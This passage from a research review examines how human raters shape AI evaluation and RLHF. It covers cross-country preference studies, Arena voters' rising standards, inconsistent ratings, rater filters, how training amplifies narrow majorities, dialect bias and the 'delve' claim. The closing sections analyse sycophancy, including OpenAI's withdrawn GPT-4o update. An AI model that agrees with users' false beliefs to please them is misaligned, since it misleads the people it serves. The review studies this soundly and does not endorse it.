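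A change in ranking between Tamil and Gujarati may reflect how well the systems pronounce each language, rather than a difference in which voices the speakers like. The way a sentence was written also affected the scores. Bulbul scored 1013 when the text spelled out numbers and symbols as words, and 1048 when it didn't, which put it level with the two systems usually just above it.

The reasons for people's votes were more stable. Anand and colleagues trained a program to predict the overall vote from the six detailed answers in some languages, and tested it on five others. It was right 86% of the time overall, and between 84% and 91% of the time in each language. Expressiveness and clarity mattered most. Listeners in different languages therefore seem to value similar things, although the test may overstate the similarity. The vote is locked before listeners give their detailed answers,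 so those answers can't change it, but someone who has just picked recording A may then mark A as better on everything, in any language.

### The same comments in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) instead kept the language the same and varied the country. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Everyone who rated a comment read the same words, so differences in how well a model writes each language couldn't affect the result. Maurer and colleagues later reanalysed these ratings.

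The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions. Ratings differed significantly between regions, but people within a region didn't agree much either. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region and the rest. Sub-Saharan Africa was the most distinctive region, with agreement of 0.14 among its own people and 0.10 with outsiders. If those two figures are comparable, disagreement was only about 4% lower within the region than with outsiders.

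As in the study of AI-generated images, these figures are probably low because the researchers favoured items that had divided earlier raters. Davani and colleagues also grouped people by moral values instead of region. One of these groups was more distinctive than any region, but members of another agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

The most striking examples of regional disagreement are the least reliable, because each region needed only three raters per comment. Four regions, including North America, judged a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while four others, including Western Europe, did not. But even if half the people in every region found a comment offensive, panels of three would divide the regions four against four by chance about 27% of the time.

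Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they read and wrote English very well. This limits the effect of fluency, but people in Egypt or China with excellent English are unlikely to be typical of their countries. About 60% of the sub-Saharan raters were between 18 and 30, compared with 31% in Oceania, so age may explain some of the gap between those regions.

Participants could also say that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the East Asian region that includes China. If weak English were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite pattern. Some people may be more willing than others to admit confusion. A rater who knows every word of a jibe at Trump supporters can also miss its point for lack of local knowledge.

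### The same answers in five countries

The largest study of this kind, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), uses chatbot answers. Meta and the polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chosen to be nationally representative. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a difficult conversation, and prepared four short answers to each. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into the local languages, so the choices had the same content in every country.

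For most prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. For instance, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. Political scientists had identified these dimensions as the main ways values vary around the world, so answers that differed along them should have been likely to reveal national differences.

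Preferences hardly differed between the five countries. In each, the average person's choices were close to the middle of both dimensions, and individuals were spread widely around it. About 1,000 people in each country saw each prompt, so a gap of 5 percentage points between two countries would have stood out on a single prompt.

The choice of prompts may have hidden some differences. The researchers didn't translate a few prompts that made little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test. Questions about marriage law or school discipline might divide countries more than travel tips do. Participants also judged answers to questions they hadn't asked.

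Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, every model leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers. This complicates comparisons of Arena votes by language, because Hindi and English voters may be judging answers that differ in values as well as wording. The two groups could therefore rank the models differently even if they wanted the same things.

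Two language groups with very different values could also produce much the same leaderboard, because a devout voter and a secular one can't show their disagreement if both answers on the screen are secular. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised that figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public preference dataset with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. They can't do this with PRISM or Arena, where most prompts have a single rater.

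The YouGov survey also allows a comparison between languages within one country. Half of the Indian participants chose to read the answers in Hindi and half in English. About 500 people in each half saw each prompt, enough to detect a gap of 6 or 7 percentage points between the halves. But Indians who prefer to read in English probably differ from the others in schooling and income, so a gap wouldn't show that language caused it. Assigning bilingual participants to a language at random would solve this problem.

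## Rising standards and unstable answers

Comparing groups of raters means treating each vote as a record of what that person prefers. But the same person may reject an answer next year that they would accept today, or pick a different winner on Thursday than on Monday. This could happen in any rater pool, however carefully recruited.

### The same models, judged more harshly

Arena's voters became harder to please between 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues showed this by studying only models that had not changed: dated versions that companies promise not to alter, such as the March 2023 GPT-4, and open models that anyone can download in a fixed form. Arena's public log contains 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 that compare two such models.

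They compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other dates. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. That share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers hardly changed in 2024, when they cast 92% of these votes. The stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, and the margin of error allows for a total change of 1.9 points in either direction that year. Rejections, by comparison, rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, but far fewer people were voting then. Because this share is an average over many pairs, opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out.

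This difference makes sense because a voter only has to compare the two answers to pick a winner, but needs a standard to reject both. LMArena left that standard to each voter, telling visitors that they might find neither response "up to your standards".

More votes rejecting both answers can still shrink the gaps on a leaderboard if such a vote counts as half a win for each model, as it did in early Arena code. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes. It leads by 83 points if 70% of all votes are decisive, but by only 66 if 56% are, even though raters still prefer the same answers.

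The rejection rate was also a poor measure of progress. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the share of all contests in which voters rejected both answers rose from 19.4% to 20.6% between those months.

### Changing voters or a changing pool

Verdicts could become harsher because stricter people join the site or because the existing voters become stricter. Chen and colleagues separated these explanations by following the same voters over time and by looking at newcomers' first votes:

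| Explanation | Same voter over time | First votes of later arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter people join, but nobody changes | No harsher | Harsher |
| People become stricter by using Arena | Harsher | No harsher |
| People become stricter as AI in general improves | Harsher | Harsher |
| **Measured rise in "both are bad" per month** | **1.90 points** | **1.25 points** |

The first column covers 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though the margin of error was 1.3 points.

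A changing pool of voters can't explain these results by itself, because it wouldn't change each voter's own standard. General progress in AI could explain both columns, but so could a mix of stricter newcomers and growing experience on Arena. Experience doesn't seem to be the main cause, since a rise of 1.50 points a month remained when the researchers held the number of earlier votes constant.

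However, each "voter" in this log is a scrambled network address, which may not correspond to one person. People in an office or university may share an address, and someone who votes at home and on a phone may have two. Some "first votes" therefore come from experienced voters, and some "same voter" comparisons involve different people. If addresses were unrelated to who was voting, the rise within an address would match the overall rise, and the two are close (1.90 and 1.71 points). The argument that individuals changed therefore depends on most addresses each belonging to a single person.

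Chen and colleagues also checked explanations unrelated to the voters. The rise appeared on easy English prompts (1.30 points a month), for models whose answers stayed the same length (1.16 points), and during periods when the voting page did not change.

Harder prompts are the most difficult explanation to rule out, because the log contains labels for each prompt but not its text. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole rise. That figure assumes even perfect information about the prompts would explain little more of the variation in votes than the labels do. Under the most generous assumption they report for the same set of labels, the figure drops to 2.7.

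The data also can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. The log ends in August 2024, so it is unknown whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

The rejection rate on Arena clearly rose for 17 of 18 unchanged models with plenty of votes. A company that watched its own model's rate would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

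Chen and colleagues corrected for this by using the other models as a reference. For each of the 18 models, they measured the monthly change in the rejection rate on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that from the model's own change. If a model's rejection rate rose from 15% to 25% while the rate on the reference pairs rose by 9 points, only 1 point of the increase could reflect a decline in the model. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still showed a clear rise, and one showed a clear fall.

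A platform could do the same by keeping a few old models in rotation, though some votes would then go to models that few people still use. A saved set of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, because unchanged models still receive new prompts. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. They don't recommend removing the drift from every published figure. If people now need more from AI, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that.

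In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train ten models, collected people's votes on them, and let the agents retrain the models using those votes. Voters never compared the old and new versions directly, so the researchers measured the gap between each version's score and that of an NVIDIA model that was included unchanged in both rounds of voting.

### When a rating may not be a preference

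Raters whose standards rise are still applying a standard, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings reflect no preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave practically random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer just to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

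They place ratings on a spectrum from no attitude to a settled preference, with a separate category for faults in the rating process. Their examples come from people who rated the same answer more than once in PRISM, on its scale of 1 to 100:

| Type of rating | What lies behind it | One person's scores for one answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
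| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask the question more carefully |
| Measurement artifact | A misread answer or misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political remark: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

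They propose four tests of a rater's consistency: judging the same item again later, judging the same request in different words, seeing two answers in the opposite order, and judging several items that involve the same value. None of these would reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, since both could be consistent.

The PRISM examples are striking but unusual. Ghafouri and colleagues looked only for scores at least 15 points apart and found 44 cases, 25 of which they classed as non-attitudes. Repeat scores in PRISM typically differed by only one point. Participants also saw several answers together, so the greeting may have appeared beside better or worse ones each time. The researchers classed a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it, so wide variation in scores for a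 greeting will almost always count as one.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average scores for those two versions also differed by 15 points, so raters as a group may have seen a difference that the researchers had dismissed.

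A defender of current methods could reply that an unstable preference is still useful. Someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object to treating every unstable answer this way, because a random answer and a weak preference look identical when each person answers only once.

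### What happens when inconsistent raters are excluded

Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. If these results hold, inconsistent ratings don't cancel out, and keeping every rater makes the combined verdict more lenient.

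The finding depends on how they measured inconsistency. For this analysis, they did not use repeated ratings. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within a theme) / (variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random)

Suppose five prompts about medicines range from a routine dosage question to a request for help poisoning someone. A careful rater might score them 5, 10, 50, 90 and 100, which gives a high ratio. Another might score all five at 80 because the subject sounds dangerous, which gives a ratio of zero. The second rater counts as more consistent despite reacting only to the topic. Scoring by topic could also help explain why "consistent" raters were harsher.

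Simulated panels of five raters gave the verdicts, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Drawing panels from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine these two counts, since 28 prompts would be 18.6% of a set of about 150.

Small panels are unstable. If 55% of raters consider a prompt harmful, most members of a random panel of five will consider it harmful only 59% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether excluding or downweighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

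### How often people repeat their choices

Asking people to make the same choice again is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

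Random answers would have matched less than half the time, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change. With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

If 68% is about right and we ignore ties, each person picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If 60% of raters usually favour model A and 40% favour model B, A would win 56% of the votes (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%), and its rating lead would shrink from 70 points to 42. Random instability of this kind narrows the gaps between models but doesn't reverse their order.

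Consistency also depends on the task. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators often contradicted themselves on complex, high-quality answers, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people gave stable ratings of how similar two answers were when they saw the pair again in the opposite order, but they disagreed with one another, especially about similarity of meaning.

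### Fatigue, haste and careless votes

There is little direct evidence on fatigue among people who compare chatbot answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. Two of the three also produced more runs of five or more identical labels in the same batches where agreement fell fastest. This looks like labelling without much attention, but three people are too few to show how common it is.

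Poor working conditions could do more damage than individual lapses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work may shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. If long shifts made everyone favour shorter answers, for example, collecting more votes under the same conditions would not average out the bias. They present this as a hypothesis, without new data. It would be hard to test because preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or time spent on the task.

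Careless voting is a more obvious risk on open sites, where visitors may vote only because they want free access to models. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, one rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

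Random votes move every contest closer to an even split. If 10% of votes are random, a 60% win rate becomes 59%, and a 70-point lead shrinks to 63 points. The shifts in rank therefore probably came from chance differences between models with similar scores. Huang and colleagues likewise found that removing two votes could change Arena's leader. Nobody knows how many of Arena's real votes are careless.

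*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attacker could also alter Arena's ranking with about a thousand votes. Arena has since strengthened its defences.

### What platforms check

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists Arena's safeguards, which include bot-detection software, a limit on votes from each network address, and the removal of duplicate prompts. These measures are better at stopping automated or repeated votes than at catching someone who votes once without reading the answers.

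The RSI Arena study tried to catch such voters too. Huang, Wang and colleagues counted a vote only if there had been enough time to read both answers, and they removed other votes they considered noisy. They also inserted contests in which one answer was off-topic:

| | Ordinary votes accepted | Attention checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,291 of 1,685 (77%) | 100 of 102 (98%) |
| Second round | 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) | 161 of 167 (96%) |

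In the first round, voters passed nearly every attention check, yet the researchers discarded almost a quarter of the ordinary votes. Passing the check doesn't show that someone has read two plausible answers carefully, because an off-topic answer is easy to spot. Outsiders can't apply the reading-time rule to Arena because its released votes don't include timings.

Repeating some questions would test consistency more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even with 20, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points for a rater who matches their earlier choice 68% of the time. Repeats are practical for contractors who judge thousands of answers, but not for Arena, where few people vote that often.

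### Whom a filter removes

Many filters test whether raters agree with other people rather than whether their own answers are consistent. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) identifies three datasets whose creators excluded raters for disagreeing with fellow raters. When groups have lasting differences in taste, such a rule can remove people for belonging to the smaller group.

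Suppose 20% of raters come from a minority that agrees with the usual answer on 60% of items, while everyone else agrees with it on 80%. The organiser tests each person on 20 items and keeps those who give the usual answer at least 14 times:

| | Share before the filter | Chance of passing | Share after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 91% | 94% |

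The minority's members might give the same answers every time and still lose most of their influence. Agreement would rise and the dataset would appear higher in quality, which dataset creators have a reason to want. Some interviewees in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that agreement scores suit subjective tasks badly, but that reviewers may still ask for them and treat low agreement as a sign of poor data. One described a similar problem with text filters that had removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular.

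Low agreement between raters is also weak evidence that they were careless. Zhao, Rush and Goyal gave four committed computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, but the students agreed very little. The researchers suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of models instead, since people may agree on that even when they disagree about single answers. But this requires many votes from each person.

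A test of self-consistency is fairer to people with unusual tastes, but it can still select for particular skills. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) asked 60 people for the probability that they would prefer one option to another, and then for the probability of the reverse. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%, which left 29 people. The remaining raters showed clearer preferences, but the test also measured how well people understood probability, so it may favour those with more mathematical education.

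Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether their measure of inconsistency was related to age, gender, race, education or politics, and found no clear links. With only 97 raters, however, they could have missed some. Their estimate for Black raters has an uncertainty range of about −0.05 to 0.11 on the inconsistency ratio. Individual raters typically differ by about 0.09, so the filter could still affect this group noticeably more than others. It would also remove more of the raters who see less harm in the prompts, so a company that used it might unintentionally train a more cautious model.

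## How raters shape the behaviour that training rewards

Removing lenient raters makes a model more cautious only if training passes on the judgments of those who remain. In theory, training both passes on and exaggerates these judgments, so a model can end up doing nearly every time what only a narrow majority of raters preferred. Showing that a particular group of raters caused a particular behaviour is harder. The cleanest way is to train copies of one model on different people's judgments and compare the results. Few researchers have done this, and much of the other evidence comes from finished models, whose behaviour may have other causes.

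### How a narrow majority becomes a habit

Suppose younger raters choose a blunt answer over a gentle one 60% of the time, and older raters choose it 40% of the time. If three quarters of the raters are younger, the pool as a whole chooses the blunt answer 55% of the time. The reward model learns only this pooled rate, so it scores the blunt answer 0.2 higher on the ξ scale.

For the final step of RLHF, Liu and colleagues give the formula for the best possible result. With only two answers, it reduces to:

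odds after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer, and β is the weight of the penalty for changing the model too much. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, an answer that 80% of raters prefer appears 99.9999% of the time when β is 0.1. Much narrower majorities grow too. If the model starts out equally likely to be blunt or gentle, the rater mix has these effects:

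| Younger raters in the pool | Raters' choices for blunt | Model is blunt, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9999% |
| 55% | 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 45% | 49% | 49% | 40% | 2% |
| 25% | 45% | 45% | 12% | Under 0.0001% |

With β at 0.1, replacing a mostly younger pool of raters with a mostly older one would turn a model that is blunt 88% of the time into one that is gentle 88% of the time, even if no rater changed their mind. The same formula applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

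Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several answers and returning the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this method, known as best-of-N, alongside RLHF. The size of the majority among raters does not affect which answer best-of-N returns. If half of a model's answers are blunt and the reward model always scores those slightly higher, the highest-scoring of four answers will be blunt 94% of the time, whether the raters split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5 in favour of bluntness.

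These figures describe ideal training, but real training usually stops short of the optimum. The reward model also has to learn the split correctly. With 2,500 comparisons between blunt and gentle answers, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, so the reward model could easily get a 51–49 split the wrong way round, and training would then amplify the mistake.

Raters' influence also depends on the starting model, and is greatest when that model is about equally likely to give either answer. If the starting model is blunt only 1% of the time, a 55% majority for bluntness raises that to just 7% when β is 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model drops an answer that the starting model almost never gave, even if many raters want it. This happened in tests on two small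 models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

Exaggerating the majority is useful if everyone has the same taste and the 45% are mistakes, because the model should then nearly always follow the 55%. Slocum and colleagues point out that much of the disagreement in the Anthropic data they used may be noise. But if the 45% come from raters with a lasting preference for gentle answers, training removes what those raters wanted. The pooled votes look the same in both cases.

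Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two settings, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and another that keeps its answers varied. At one value of the second setting, the model gives each answer in proportion to its support among raters, apart from the starting model's leanings. Quality fell at high settings, and a compromise value worked best. In one example, a model trained with ordinary DPO wrote two stories about a doctor and named her Dr. Amelia both times, while a model trained with the split penalty named her Dr. Alanna in one story and Dr. Emma Hughes in the other.

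### The same model trained on different people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of raters directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering, so the raters saw a lot of objectionable text.

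The researchers then trained seven models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers:

| Trained on ratings by | Compared with | Quality | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters | Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
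| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Ali and colleagues treat these as differences of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Each appeared only in the quality the models were trained on. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, had no clear effect on emotional awareness.

The paper also gives much larger figures, but these compare groups of raters rather than trained models. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black raters rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings and probably describe differences in odds rather than in average scores.

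Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps the models changed less in training because those ratings were already high. Or GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as White and liberal raters do. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show how each group would have judged the trained models. Asking Black and White raters to compare the models trained on their ratings would show whether each group preferred its own.

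Because the models in each comparison differed only in their training ratings, the ratings must have caused the differences in behaviour. It is less certain that the raters' gender, politics or race caused them. Each answer had about three raters, so the two groups' training sets probably covered partly different answers. All seven models also learned from the same samples of people, so their agreement doesn't show that another sample of women and men would produce the same gap. Training on randomly chosen halves of the raters would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

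The method for handling disagreement made a bigger difference than the choice of rater group. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model. Averaging the ratings of each answer reduced it by 0.229, and taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, partly because only about 15% of answers qualified. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data doesn't explain why averaging did better. If one rater in three finds an answer very toxic, that rating affects the average but not the majority vote.

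### Whose opinions reward models match

Researchers can also start with a finished model and see whose opinions it resembles. In an influential 2023 paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of different groups of Americans.

Chatbots sometimes refuse such questions, or change their answers when the format changes. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, avoided this problem by testing seven open reward models, which give every option a score. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups to 493 questions:

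alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers) / (largest possible distance)

For answers on an ordered scale, the distance is how far answers must move along the scale, on average, to turn one set into the other. If a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% across four options, a reward model with the reverse split would still score 0.67. One that rated all four options equally would score 0.83, so a high score can come from a reward model that favours none of them.

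On questions drawn from PRISM, using a different measure of distance, the reward models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The order of groups by closeness of match varied less between models. On the Pew questions, the seven reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They were a poorer match for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views.

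One would expect a different result if reward models simply copied their raters, since the contractors whose backgrounds are known were mostly highly educated. The measure may explain part of the pattern. People with strong political views tend to choose options at the ends of a scale, so their answers look unlike those of a reward model that scores every option equally. Including an artificial reward model of this kind would test the explanation.

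Even a reliable match would only be a correlation. A reward model typically starts as a language model trained on text, so it may have acquired its leanings before it was trained on any ratings. Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups with prompts, and found no evidence that this overcame their biases.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared texts in African American English with versions in mainstream American English. Reward models were 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences for the African American English texts, often scored them lower, and favoured mainstream replies even to prompts in African American English. A model trained on those scores could learn to answer in a different dialect from the user's. Mire and colleagues mention unrepresentative rater samples as one possible source of bias, but they did not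 train reward models on different raters either.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less uniform pattern. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in African American texts than to words found only in the standard versions. But in complete reasoning problems, they penalised dialect by amounts that varied with the task and model.

Some of the disadvantage arose before any rater was involved. Language models learn from general text by making small adjustments after each passage. The adjustments for a passage in African American English and for its standard English equivalent differed more than those for two unrelated standard English passages. Recruiting more African American raters might help, but it would not remove all of the bias.

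### The "delve" claim

In 2024 the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT overuses words such as "delve" because they are more common in the English of the people who rate its answers, such as Nigerians. If he is right, the raters visibly influenced ChatGPT's vocabulary. The claim also caused offence, and *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) argues that one version of it presents Nigerian English as contaminating everyone else's. When the investor Paul Graham described "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT, critics replied that the word was normal to them. Their replies show that people used "delve" before chatbots did, but they don't show where chatbots picked it up.

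The claim depends partly on "delve" being unusually common in Nigerian English. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", that had surged in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT overused. It found no sign that these words were especially common in any national variety of English, although most of its samples contained only about a million words. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian texts as in American ones, but the Nigerian figure is based on five word pairs out of 400,000, which may come from as few as three uses of the word.

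Raters would also have to prefer such words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first compared Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between scientific abstracts of similar length. The participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

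This doesn't show that African raters are unusual, because nobody from elsewhere judged the same abstracts. The researchers also left out "delve" because it had become notorious. Even the general preference is less certain than it seems, because the main test treats 4,039 ratings from only 213 people as independent. A second analysis accounts for repeated ratings, but it tests whether the share differs from zero when it should test whether it differs from half. Its margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the raters may have had no preference.

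If the 52.4% preference is real, though, training could make it much stronger. By the formula above, a model that started out evenly split would use the favoured wording 72% of the time with β at 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.01. Slocum and colleagues similarly argue that training can make a model choose one synonym almost every time, even if raters barely care which one it uses. The preference need not come from the raters' nationality. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may favour these words because they are young, or because they skim unfamiliar texts and take scholarly vocabulary as a sign of quality.

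Chooi compared Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Scale AI closed its labelling platform in Nigeria between the two releases, which probably changed who did the rating. Before their final training, the two models resembled Nigerian and American English to a similar degree. Afterwards, Llama 2 had moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 had moved away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", which Chooi links to the formal style that Nigerian schools encourage.

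This is the best evidence that raters' English can affect a model's English, but it falls short of an experiment. Chooi infers that Nigerians rated Llama 2's answers from Meta's likely use of Scale. Meta may have changed other parts of the training too, and the Nigerian and American samples may differ in subject as well as dialect. "Delve" itself became more common in both models:

| | Word pairs with "delve" before final training | After |
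|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 of 256,597 | 7 of 223,695 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 of 243,634 | 12 of 243,718 |

Llama 3.1 probably had no Nigerian raters, yet it used "delve" more often than Llama 2. This comparison gives little reason to believe that African raters taught chatbots to say the word, though Chooi considers the counts too small to settle the matter.

### Users who like to be agreed with

Raters can also pass on preferences that have little to do with age or nationality, such as a preference for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction in 55% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, training would raise the model's rate of agreement to 76%.

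Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Over the answers that the starting model would give:

change in a behaviour = covariance of the behaviour with e^(r/β) / average of e^(r/β)

The reward r is the score for each answer. The covariance is positive when the behaviour tends to occur in answers with large values of e^(r/β). Because e^(r/β) grows steeply with r, the highest-scoring answers count for far more than the rest. A few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can therefore increase flattery even if corrections score better on average. The researchers found that reward models often favoured agreement, and this shifted behaviour in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

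In the best-known case of sycophancy, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update after users complained that the chatbot had become fawning. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), that the changes had weakened its main reward signal.

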